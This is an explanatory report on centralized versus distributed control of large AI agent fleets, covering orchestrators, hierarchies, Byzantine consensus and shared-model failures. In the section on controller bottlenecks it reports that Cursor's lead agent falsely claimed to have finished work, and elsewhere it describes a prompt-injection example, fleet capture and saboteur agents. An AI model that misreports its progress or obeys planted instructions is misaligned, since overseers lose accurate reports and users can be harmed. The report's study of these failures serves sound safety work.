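# Centralized versus distributed control of large fleets of AI agents

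## What central and distributed control of agents mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in repeated steps, using tools. Companies and laboratories now run these agents in groups of hundreds or thousands, and a group of that size needs a way to divide the work and handle mistakes. Under centralized control, one controller directs all the agents, and their messages pass through it. Under distributed control, the agents coordinate directly with one another, and no single controller directs them all. Many systems combine the two.

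The choice between central and distributed control affects efficiency, how far one mistake can spread, how many agents a single intruder could redirect, and whether anyone can switch off the whole fleet. Engineers of power grids and factories faced versions of these problems long before language models existed, and scholars of government have long argued about when one authority works better than several. But "central" and "distributed" are imprecise terms, and a fleet can easily be both, in different respects.

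### Agents, fleets and controllers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once and stops. The language model does the planning. The software around it, called the "harness", turns the model's output into actions, such as a database search or a payment, and feeds the results back to the model. One design can run as many copies. Each running copy is a separate agent with its own context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier steps the model works from.

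A fleet is any number of agents that run at the same time, whether or not they communicate. The term is broader than the common "multi-agent system", which Reid and colleagues reserve for agents that can affect what the others do or know. They include indirect effects, so two agents that read and write the same file count as connected even if they never send each other messages.

A controller is anything that both assigns work to the agents and can overrule them. A queue that passes the next task to the next free agent is not a controller, because it cannot overrule them. A controller can be a person, an ordinary program or another AI agent, which is called an orchestrator. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, can run with either a program or an orchestrator in control. A script can hold the whole plan, or the model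 can choose turn by turn which helper agents to start. The difference matters in practice because a person can read the script before the run begins but cannot read an orchestrator's decisions before it makes them.

Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 agents on refund claims. In each round, every agent receives one claim and decides whether to pay it, and on average an agent is wrong 2% of the time. That average could mean about 20 scattered mistakes in every round, or 49 rounds without a mistake followed by one in which all 1,000 agents are wrong. The retailer can budget for scattered mistakes, but a round of 1,000 wrong decisions could be over before anyone at the company notices.

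### Four ways to connect agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared four designs in tests, each defined by the channels between agents: independent, centralized, decentralized (called "distributed" in this report) and hybrid.

| Design | Who can message whom | Who can overrule whom | In the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent only hands in its result | No agent can overrule another | Every agent decides its claim alone; a program collects the decisions |
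| Centralized | The controller and each agent; agents never write to each other | The controller can overrule any agent | An orchestrator hands out claims, reads the decisions and can reverse them |
| Distributed | Agents write directly to one another | No single agent can; the group settles differences by agreement or vote | Agents consult one another about doubtful claims |
| Hybrid | The controller and each agent, plus some agents directly | The controller can overrule any agent | Agents consult one another, and an orchestrator can still reverse the result |

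Independent agents and agents under distributed control both work without anyone in charge, but they behave differently. Under distributed control, an agent can receive both errors and corrections from its peers, while an independent agent receives neither. In Kim and colleagues' independent design, a program joins the agents' outputs at the end without comparing them or taking a vote. They chose this design so that any gain would have to come from parallel work alone.

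A centralized fleet of 1,000 agents needs 1,000 channels, one from the controller to each agent. Letting every agent write to every other would take 499,500 channels, one for each pair, so a distributed fleet of that size would more plausibly use a shared forum or file, or let each agent write to a few neighbours.

Which agents can communicate with each other does not determine which one has final authority. Kim and colleagues treat the orchestrator's power to override other agents as a separate setting, alongside the rules for combining outputs and for deciding when to stop. An orchestrator without that power acts more as a message relay than as a manager. Even when one agent does have authority, that authority can come from nothing more than a prompt. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a set of experiments in which groups of agents had to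 build a computer game together. One version of the prompt named a single agent "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it, but all of them kept access to a common forum, which made the design a hybrid.

Researchers also use "hybrid" in more than one way. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies systems by where decision-making authority lies. It calls a fleet hybrid if the upper level sets the strategy and the agents below have some freedom in carrying it out. Under this definition, a fleet can be hybrid even if its lower agents never message each other. The narrower meaning, a controller plus direct messages between agents, is more useful for tracing errors because it identifies the routes an error can take.

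### What else can be central

Channels and overruling concern who decides what each agent does next. A fleet's components, permissions and ownership can also be central or distributed, and the way its tasks are directed doesn't determine any of these.

Components are the parts that agents have in common, such as a model, a set of instructions, a payment tool or a cloud provider. A monoculture forms when many agents or organizations rely on the same or very similar models. Qi and colleagues note that agents from a single model can share interfaces and tools, which reduces engineering work and simplifies coordination. But a shared component can be hard to remove later. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model inside a working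 application, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was nearly as simple as changing a setting.

One fleet in Anthropic's game-building experiments had distributed direction and central components. In the basic version, no agent was in charge. The agents were prompted to form teams and work with each other, and they had a forum and a shared store of code. In an early version, agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 out of 30 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's explanation is that only context, surrounding software and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another. Where these are alike, agents tend to act alike, even with a huge range of possible actions. Distributing control among 30 agents therefore did not produce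 30 independent choices of name.

A duplicate name is only a nuisance, but the equivalent in the refund fleet would be several hundred agents that all accept the same kind of forged receipt. Spreading control of the agents' tasks more widely would not fix this.

Permissions are the limits on what agents may do, such as reading a customer's file or paying out up to a certain sum. One office can set them for a whole fleet even if the agents divide the work among themselves. The power to stop agents belongs in the same category, and it can be split. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code user can halt one agent or an entire run, and an organization can switch off scripted runs for all its staff. That switch gives the organization central control over new scripted runs but doesn't stop those already in progress.

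Agents can have one owner, several owners under common rules, or owners so scattered that no common authority exists. A single owner can still rely on outside suppliers. Suppose the retailer's agents run on a model that an AI company operates. Reid and colleagues treat the customer and the vendor in such a case as jointly deploying one agent, so the retailer still governs the whole fleet, though it depends on a component that another firm maintains. Conversely, ten retailers could each own and manage a fleet, with no contact between them, and all rent the same model.

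### Correlated failure, error propagation and capture

Correlated failure means that agents fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If two refund agents are each wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same round 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 rounds. If both are wrong once in 100 rounds instead, their failures are correlated. The likely cause is something the agents share, such as a flaw in their model or an ambiguous sentence in their instructions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared cause makes several parts fail, and a common-mode failure when the parts also fail in the same way. Reid and colleagues point out that a company that starts many agents from one specification copies any flaw in it exactly, which has no real parallel in a workforce of independently minded employees.

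Error propagation requires a connection between agents, through which one agent takes another's mistake as valid input and adopts it. Suppose a refund agent wrongly concludes that claims for broken glass need no photograph, and writes this into a file of tips that the other agents consult. Within a few rounds, hundreds of them may be paying such claims without evidence. Their failures are now also correlated, since correlated failure is a pattern in the results and error propagation is one way it can arise. Asking what would happen if every link between the agents were cut helps distinguish propagation from a common cause. The bad tip would stop spreading, but a blind spot in the model they all share would remain.

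Capture happens when some party gains control of a fleet, or of the people who govern it, and uses it against those it should serve. It doesn't require a flaw or a mistake by any agent. A thief who gets into the refund instructions could add a rule that certain accounts always receive refunds, and 1,000 agents would follow it. An insider such as a manager might order the fleet to reject valid claims in the last week of a quarter, which would look like good performance on a cost report. Making the agents more reliable would reduce the 2% error rate, but it would also make them more likely to carry out a captor's instructions correctly.

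A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops or corrupts the whole system. An orchestrator is the obvious candidate, but a fleet without one can still have a single point of failure, such as a shared model or payment tool.

### How organizations run fleets in late 2026

Most companies do not yet run anything like a coordinated fleet. Reid and colleagues talked to firms including online marketplaces, insurers and financial companies, and found that as of mid-2026 many had several agents but few had deliberately connected them. Agents mostly interacted by accident, through a shared document or calendar. The sample is small and the market changes quickly, but the findings suggest that a typical corporate fleet is still closer to the independent design than to any other. The refund fleet is still a realistic example, because the firms that did put agents in front of customers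 tended to give them narrow, high-volume jobs.

Programming is the exception. Anthropic offers Claude Code users several of the designs. Helper agents report only to the conversation that started them, which is centralized control. An "agent team", an experimental feature that is off by default, is a hybrid because its members have a lead agent but can also message each other. For larger jobs, users can run the scripts, which Anthropic limits to 1,000 agents per run. By default, at most 16 of those agents work at the same time, and users can raise that number to 256.

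Laboratories use far more agents than this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its agents had the solution within 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the effort at roughly 10,000 agents and a cost in the millions of dollars, but the number of agents does not show who directed whom.

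Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once on one project at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor started with a distributed design in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to keep two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the lock too long or never released it, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. A scheme without locks removed that bottleneck, but the agents then kept to small, safe changes and avoided hard problems.

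So Cursor split the roles among planners, workers and a judge. Planners create tasks and can start other planners for particular areas, workers complete tasks without coordinating with each other, and the judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In January, Fortune (2026) likened the result to a software team. The fleet wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. A tree of planners, rather than a single agent, directs the fleet from above. The agents are less uniform than in many fleets because Cursor picks a different model for each role. Cursor also tried an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers, but removed it after finding that it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

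## The case for a single controller

People who favor a single controller argue that something in the fleet has to see the whole job. An agent that sees only its own part cannot tell that another agent is doing the same work, or undoing it. Suppose a customer claims a refund for a broken lamp, and so does the friend who received the lamp as a gift. Two independent agents would each see a valid claim, and the retailer would pay twice. An orchestrator that reads both decisions can reverse one. Because every assignment and result passes through the orchestrator, it also gives the retailer one place to check work and change rules, and one party to hold responsible.

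### Why developers choose a controller

Several well-known products use a single controller. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions Claude Code and Claude Research, which coordinates several copies of a model. In Claude Research, a lead agent plans a strategy and then starts subagents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) compares this arrangement to companies, where managers plan and review while others execute. An agent that does both jobs tends to get tunnel vision.

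Cursor first tried agents of equal status. When that failed, the company put one lead agent in charge of delivering the whole plan. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this resolved many of the coordination problems, because workers could concentrate on narrow tasks while one agent was responsible for the result.

A fleet's owner can also change a rule in one place, as Cursor did in the same project. Its agents had been told to build a browser from scratch, but they still used outside code libraries. Listing the forbidden libraries in the instructions for a later run fixed the problem. This example supports central instructions, which a fleet of equals could also share, but a controller can also reject work that breaks the rule. Bad instructions spread just as widely. When Cursor gave a vague order to implement the browser's specifications, agents got absorbed in features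 that hardly anyone uses. An intruder who took over the controller could also direct the whole fleet.

Cursor had less success with checking all work in one place. In principle, a controller can reject a mistake before other agents build on it. But when Cursor required every change to be perfect before an agent could submit it, one typo could halt the whole fleet, as many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. The quality-control agent that Cursor later removed had been a single checkpoint for hundreds of workers. Lin now recommends tolerating a small, steady error rate and cleaning up a copy of the code before release.

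*OrgAgent* (2026) names control and accountability as the main advantage of hierarchy, and slower communication and less flexibility as its drawbacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that decentralized systems are hard to debug because their behavior is hard to trace. An orchestrator's log shows which agent got which task and who accepted the result. The orchestrator also gives the operator an obvious place to stop the fleet. It cannot pay damages itself, so outsiders still have to seek them from the company that runs it.

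A single controller can also save money, because few steps in a large job need the best model and central planning puts most of those steps in one place. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes fleets that rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work, the run cost $10,565, of which the workers accounted for $9,373. When Anthropic's Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model did the work, the run cost $1,339, of which the workers accounted for $411. Both fleets eventually passed every test.

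Hierarchy can also grow without anyone specifying it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organization of one "CEO" and up to eight specialists, and rewarded the agents only for the collective result. During training on software projects, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. But the agents had a CEO from the start, so training could add layers of management but not produce an organization without a boss. Direct comparisons are less favorable to hierarchy. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the evidence contradictory and cites one study in which flat teams beat hierarchical ones on four tests of commonsense and social reasoning.

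### How an orchestrator works

*AdaptOrch* (2026) describes the lead agent's job as decomposing, assigning, monitoring and reconciling work, in that order. Most systems also need a way to retry. Suppose the retailer asks an orchestrator to settle a day's 1,000 claims and report any signs of fraud. The orchestrator first breaks the job into subtasks and notes which depend on others. Agents can settle the claims in parallel, but the fraud report has to wait for their decisions.

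Next, the orchestrator assigns the subtasks and decides what each agent needs to know. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of doing this on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose AI assistants. Subagents that received only an instruction lacked important clues from earlier steps, and those that received the orchestrator's entire history also got a lot of irrelevant material. Results were best when the orchestrator selected and condensed the relevant parts. In Zarov and colleagues' system, the CEO also decides which tools each specialist may use, and can hire and fire specialists during the job.

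The orchestrator monitors the agents' progress mostly by waiting for messages, and it usually cannot see how they reach their results. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a subagent's intermediate steps stay hidden from the parent agent, which keeps the parent's context short. The refund orchestrator might therefore read "receipt valid, paid $40" without seeing the receipt.

The orchestrator then combines the results and resolves contradictions, such as the two claims for one lamp. If a result is missing or looks wrong, the orchestrator can send the task back with a correction, give it to another agent or change the plan.

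### The controller as a bottleneck

The controller needs 1,000 links, while connecting every pair of agents would take 499,500. The gap widens as the fleet grows. If the fleet doubles, the controller needs 2,000 links and the fully connected fleet needs 1,999,000. But these totals don't show that every link in the centralized fleet leads to the same agent.

A single controller can read only so much. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) expresses the limit as Nm ≤ W, where N is the number of agents, m is the length of each report, and W is the controller's context window, the most text its model can take in at once. Both lengths are counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If 1,000 refund agents each send a 500-token report, the controller needs room for 500,000 tokens. A 200,000-token window would hold 400 of the reports and nothing else.

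The controller's decisions can get worse long before its context window is full. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that an orchestrator has to reread its whole history at each step to find its place in the task, and that models reason less well as this history grows. It proposes letting an ordinary program run the schedule and call the model only for particular jobs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) adds that an orchestrator's weaknesses affect the entire system, because the agents below it generally cannot see the full task.

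A later version of Cursor's lead agent had to plan, explore, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the job was done. It went to sleep at random, stopped other agents, did the work itself and reported that it had finished when it had not.

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the bottleneck. They first ran four existing designs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the orchestrator, and classified the failures by hand. The orchestrator's planning and routing errors caused 67.7% of the failures, and errors by the executors, the agents that carry out the steps, caused the rest. Some of the orchestrator's errors stem from executors' mistakes, because working around those mistakes gives the orchestrator more to keep track of.

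In their main experiment, an orchestrator directed seven executors through 679 tasks, with at most 20 steps per task. At each step it gave every executor a probability of being the right one to act next. Zhu and colleagues condensed these probabilities into a measure of uncertainty called entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when the orchestrator is certain and about 2.8 when all seven executors seem equally suitable. They then modeled how entropy changes during a task as the sum of a constant and two changing terms:

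- a wave that dies away as the orchestrator settles on an approach
- β ln(t + 1), which rises with the number of steps t as material piles up in the orchestrator's context. The larger β is, the more the pile-up disturbs the model.

The curve fits the data closely, but it has six adjustable numbers and the main fits cover only six steps, so the match only weakly supports the theory. A separate test is more persuasive. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the executors' outputs with clean, correct evidence, β fell from 0.47 to 0.16 and the initial size of the wave fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty apparently came from the reports it read.

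The best orchestrator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 44% of the tasks, while GPT-5 completed 12%. At a lower reasoning setting, GPT-5 used about 69% fewer tokens, and its share of correct steps rose from 25% to 30%. Zhu and colleagues call this the "reasoning trap" and suggest that a model's long deliberations crowd out the reports from its subagents. The effect does not seem to be general. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that explicit thinking helped most when the orchestrator used it. With thinking on, a small orchestrator scored between 23.0 and 23.6 on GAIA whether its subagents were tiny or four times its size.

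Both studies suggest that a fleet depends heavily on its orchestrator. The models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much stronger, so the success rates are out of date. But seven executors are also far easier for an orchestrator to manage than 1,000 would be.

### A tree of controllers

The usual answer to the bottleneck is to put controllers under the controller. If each can handle 20 subordinates, 1,000 agents need 50 controllers directly above them, three above those, and one at the top, for a total of 54 in three levels. The tree has 1,053 links, only slightly more than the 1,000 a single controller needs. Liu and colleagues' limit now applies to each controller separately, as bm ≤ W, where b is the number of direct subordinates. Twenty reports of 500 tokens take up only 10,000 tokens. As *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) sets out, the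 size of each level is the product of the spans of control above it, so three full levels of controllers with 20 subordinates each could direct 8,000 agents.

Cursor adopted its tree of planners after the single lead agent broke down. The planner at the root is responsible for the whole job and writes no code. When a worker finishes a task, it sends one report to the planner that requested it, including any doubts and departures from the plan. Lin suspects that the design succeeds more because it saves context than because agents work in parallel. Workers don't have to keep track of the larger goal, and the low-level details of their work don't fill up the planners' context.

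The first drawback of adding layers of controllers is delay. When a refund agent sends a question to the top controller, the question and answer take six messages instead of two, and controllers have to act five times instead of once. At 30 seconds per action, the answer takes two and a half minutes instead of half a minute. Messages may also have to wait until the recipient finishes what it is doing, as they do in Zarov and colleagues' system. Even so, a single controller that read 1,000 reports one after another would keep most of its agents waiting far longer.

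The tree also loses detail, because each controller passes up a summary. If each summary keeps 90% of what the top controller would need, 73% is left after three levels, and the lost detail may be what matters most. Suppose a fraud produces one odd receipt for each of the 50 lowest controllers, and each leaves it out as trivial. The top controller never learns that there were 50, though a single controller reading all 1,000 reports might have spotted the fraud.

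Whether more levels of controllers help or hurt depends on how much information each message loses. Liu and colleagues analyze yes-or-no questions on which each controller takes a majority vote of the answers below it, which strengthens a weak signal that lossy messages then weaken. Suppose agents are right 55% of the time, with independent errors and three votes per controller. If messages keep 90% of the agents' edge over a coin toss, accuracy rises to 56.7% after one level and 59.0% after two. If they keep only 60%, accuracy falls to 54.5% and then 54.0%, and enough levels would bring it down to chance. With three votes per controller, messages must keep more than two-thirds of the edge for added levels to help. Shared mistakes raise that threshold, because voting cannot cancel an error that all three agents make.

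Liu and colleagues also prove that without a limit on context, one central reader would do at least as well as any tree, because a summary can lose information but never add any. *OrchBench* (2026) similarly found in simulations that the average quality advantage of groups of agents over a single agent shrank from 0.302 to 0.007 as the context limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. On the largest problems, with 100 subtasks, groups still led by 0.362 at the higher limit. Longer context windows should therefore reduce the need for trees, except on jobs too big to fit in the window.

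Even the figure of 20 subordinates per controller depends on a well-designed tree. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared hierarchies designed by people with hierarchies generated by language models. The variance in the number of subordinates per manager was 1.48 in the human designs and 7.48 in the models' designs, or 5.08 when a critic reviewed them. In a lopsided tree, some controllers can become as overloaded as the single controller was.

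Finally, using several planners can bring back the duplicated work that a single controller was supposed to prevent. Lin calls this "split-brain" design, in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same thing in different ways. In one SQLite run, Cursor's older fleet produced 54 code packages, three of them for the same database language, and more than 70,000 conflicting changes in under two hours. A redesigned fleet using the same model produced nine packages and fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Cursor changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them made the difference. Planners must now ensure that no two branches below them decide the same question. Agents also record their decisions in shared design documents, so information no longer travels only up and down the tree.

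## The case for distributed control

When controllers are arranged in a tree, the top controller has far less to read, but its mistakes can still misdirect every branch. People who favor distributed control would rather have no top controller. They argue that agents can settle most questions with the few others that have the relevant information, and that a fleet without a top controller is harder to disable or take over.

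### Why some researchers want no controller

An attacker who wants to disrupt a centralized fleet knows to target the agent in charge. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes the same weakness in systems where one agent leads and the others vote on its proposals. A malicious leader wastes a round, and several malicious leaders in a row can delay the group for a long time. If the leader is honest but mediocre, the group may accept its answer even when another agent had a better one.

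Another argument for distributed control is that the agents with the relevant information should make the decisions. If a courier changes its damage form overnight, the refund agents that handle its parcels notice first. Under distributed control, they could agree on a new rule among themselves. In a centralized fleet, they have to report the change to the orchestrator and wait for a new rule. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists this slow adaptation among the drawbacks of central orchestration, along with the bottleneck at the orchestrator. Distributed control is meant to avoid that bottleneck. If each agent deals with only a few others, doubling the fleet only doubles the number of messages. But the paper's experiments used teams of at most 16 agents, so the advantage for a fleet of 1,000 is still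 theoretical.

Sometimes agents can't share a controller. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) points out that orchestration works well inside one organization but not among agents with different owners. A retailer and a courier may both want their agents to settle a damage claim, but neither would let the other's orchestrator overrule its own agents.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and colleagues, is mainly concerned with power. It proposes strict limits on what each agent can see and do. Broad competence would come from combining narrow agents, much as a firm combines specialists. For example, no single office assistant should be able to do all three of the following: read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone, because a malicious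 page could instruct it to send the data out. In the refund fleet, the agents that read customers' letters would have no access to payments.

Hyland and colleagues accept that these limits reduce general capability somewhat for the same computing power, and that interactions among many agents can be hard to predict. They allow orchestrators as long as these are bounded too, because an orchestrator with unrestricted access would recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid. Their argument is therefore more about permissions than about who directs whom. A thousand equal agents would fail their test if each could empty the retailer's bank account, while a centralized fleet with a narrow orchestrator might pass.

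### How agents coordinate without a controller

Agents without a controller need a way to find each other, a way to exchange messages, and a rule for making decisions based on those messages. Chopra and colleagues note that existing standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, cover the first two but not the third.

The simplest way for agents to agree without a central controller is for each to apply the same calculation to the same information. Suppose three refund agents value a broken lamp at $40, $45 and $90. If each receives all three figures and takes the middle one, all settle on $45. In a large fleet, an agent hears only from its neighbors, so it adjusts its figure a little in each round, and information from distant agents reaches it over several rounds. When work divides into parts, an agent can ask a peer to take on a part, and that peer can ask others.

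These methods can fail if an agent sends different figures to different peers. The peers then apply the same rule to different information and may reach different decisions without knowing it.

### Agreement when some agents are faulty

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty through a story about generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. Engineers still use "Byzantine" for a fault that can make a component behave in any way, including sending false messages to some components but not others.

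With three generals, one traitor is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, and the second lieutenant says that his own order was "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He has to obey the order he received, in case the commander is loyal. The second lieutenant has to obey his order for the same reason, so a traitorous commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

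Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander told them, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants each have two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports and make the same decision.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that a group of n members can always reach agreement despite f arbitrary faults if n ≥ 3f + 1, and that no method can guarantee agreement with fewer members. A fleet of 1,000 agents can therefore tolerate up to 333 faulty ones.

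*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives an intuitive reason why a fleet of 1,000 agents can tolerate at most 333 faulty ones when messages can arrive late. The fleet must be able to act on 667 replies, because 333 faulty agents might never answer. But the 333 missing agents might only be slow, in which case up to 333 of the 667 replies could be false. The 334 honest replies would still outnumber them. With 334 faulty agents, the fleet would have to act on 666 replies, of which 334 could be false and only 332 honest.

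Digital signatures relax the limit when messages arrive on time, because a faulty agent can no longer misquote others without being detected. Pease and colleagues showed that 2f + 1 agents can then tolerate f faulty ones, so 1,000 agents could tolerate 499.

The guarantee requires a lot of communication in a large fleet. The original method takes f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f faults, so tolerating 333 faults takes 334 rounds. Castro and Liskov's method takes only three phases, but in two of them nearly every member sends a message to every other, which comes to about two million messages per decision for 1,000 agents. A fleet would more plausibly leave such decisions to a small committee.

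The limit also applies to faults regardless of their cause. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently, and they recommend that each member run different software under a different administrator, with a different password. A fleet of identical agents meets none of these conditions. The retailer expects about 20 scattered mistakes per round, far below the limit of 333. But if 400 agents share a model that accepts a certain kind of forged receipt, one such receipt puts the fleet over the limit. If all 1,000 share it, they will unanimously approve the payment.

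Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, shows how using different programs can keep one bug from stopping a whole system. Its members vote to make transactions final, using any of several competing programs called clients, and a vote needs two-thirds of the network. *Mainnet postmortems*, from the client Prysm, describes two incidents. In May 2023, a flaw shared by several clients cut participation to 40% one day and 31% the next. The network stopped finalizing transactions for about 25 minutes the first time and about an hour the second. In December 2025, a similar bug hit only Prysm. Participation fell to 75%, which was enough for the network to keep finalizing transactions.

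Prysm credits the better outcome to the variety of clients. It also warns that a rival client may have had over 56% of the network afterwards, and that a bug in a client with more than two-thirds of the network could make it finalize invalid transactions. A shared flaw can thus stop a group from agreeing or, if common enough, make it agree on something false.

Language models add another difficulty because the guarantee holds only if healthy members follow the procedure, and language models may not. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether 15 honest agents, all running on a small Llama model, could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In theory, that many honest agents can tolerate seven saboteurs. In one set of ten trials per condition, the honest agents agreed in 60% of trials without saboteurs, 30% with two and 20% with four. When ordinary code discarded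 the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, the agents agreed every time.

That result favors putting the agreement procedure in code instead of a prompt. But the saboteurs proposed extreme numbers and didn't know about the filter, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that plausible false values could get past it. Most agents also exchange text, which has no highest or lowest value to discard. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea by having each agent rate its confidence in its neighbors' answers and filter them accordingly.

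### Choosing an answer without a leader

Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, lets a group of agents choose among written answers without a leader. Several worker agents answer the same question separately and send their answers to evaluators. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether the answer contradicts known facts or its own logic. The evaluators then exchange scores and combine them with the same formula, so the honest ones all select the same answer.

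The formula is the geometric median, which treats each evaluator's five scores as a point in space and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them: arg min Σ‖z − Aₖ‖, where Aₖ is the point for evaluator k. An extreme score moves this result much less than it would move an average. In one example with nine evaluators, a corrupt one gave the best answer zero. The answer's average would have fallen to 79 out of 100, but its geometric median was 88 and it still won.

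DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Jo and Park estimated that a leader-based system would answer 64 correctly if the leader needed two-thirds of the votes, and 50 if it needed a simple majority. Instead of running those systems, they assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way down the evaluators' list in the first case and halfway down in the second. The comparison therefore shows little more than that the top answer on the list tends to be better than one further down. The timing simulations also favored DecentLLMs, because all the corrupt leaders came first. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many agents were corrupt, while the leader-based systems slowed down with each corrupt agent.

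Jo and Park's more informative test started with eight honest evaluators and added corrupt ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. A correct answer won with up to six corrupt evaluators, but the bad answer won with seven, just under half of the group. The honest evaluators ran on models from four companies, which makes a shared blind spot less likely than in a fleet that runs on one model. Even so, they ranked one wrong answer above a correct one.

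### Loops and failed handoffs

DecentLLMs makes only one decision, but most jobs have parts that depend on each other. Critics say that agents without a controller handle such jobs badly, and Chopra and colleagues, who favor distributed control, largely agree. They write that agents that coordinate only through free-form messages fall into endless loops, hand tasks back and forth, or fail to notice that they have finished. A refund agent might send a doubtful receipt to a fraud agent, which returns it for confirmation, and then each waits for the other. Cursor's agents of equal status got stuck similarly when they held on to their locks.

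Chopra and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) offers some evidence on failure to finish. Groups of four to 16 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start, and two-thirds had to vote to stop. None of the agents was faulty, but only 41.6% of the runs succeeded. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16, and most failures were timeouts. The study used two small models, and the better one succeeded 75.4% of the time when its prompt didn't mention saboteurs and 59.1% when the prompt warned of possible saboteurs. Today's best models would probably do much better.

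Nguyen and colleagues try to solve the problem by making clear who is responsible for each task. When one agent asks another for help, it opens a "commitment", a record of the requested result, the test for completion, the budget and the deadline. The request binds the second agent only if it accepts. The second agent then has to do the work and report any trouble, and the first has to monitor progress and check the result. If the second agent passes part of the task to a third, it is still responsible to the first agent for the whole result.

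Suppose a refund agent asks a fraud agent to check a receipt by noon, and the fraud agent's image tool breaks. The fraud agent reports the failure, and the refund agent closes the commitment and asks someone else, while the rest of the fleet keeps working. If nobody replies, the record of the commitment expires at noon, so neither agent waits forever. Fixed rules also keep agents from starting a task before the request is accepted or reopening a finished one.

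Nguyen and colleagues compared this mechanism with ten others, both centralized and distributed, in teams of 16 agents. In two of the tests, Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live, they divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. Some tools in Claw-Eval also fail by design.

| Test | Model | Score with commitments | Best competing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 |
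| Claw-Eval | GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 |

AgentVerse, a centralized system, was the best competitor in three of the four rows. On Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4, agents with commitments reported every tool failure and changed course after 99% of them. The change solved or bypassed the problem 67% of the time. Agents in GPTSwarm, another competitor, changed course almost as often, but this helped only 33% of the time.

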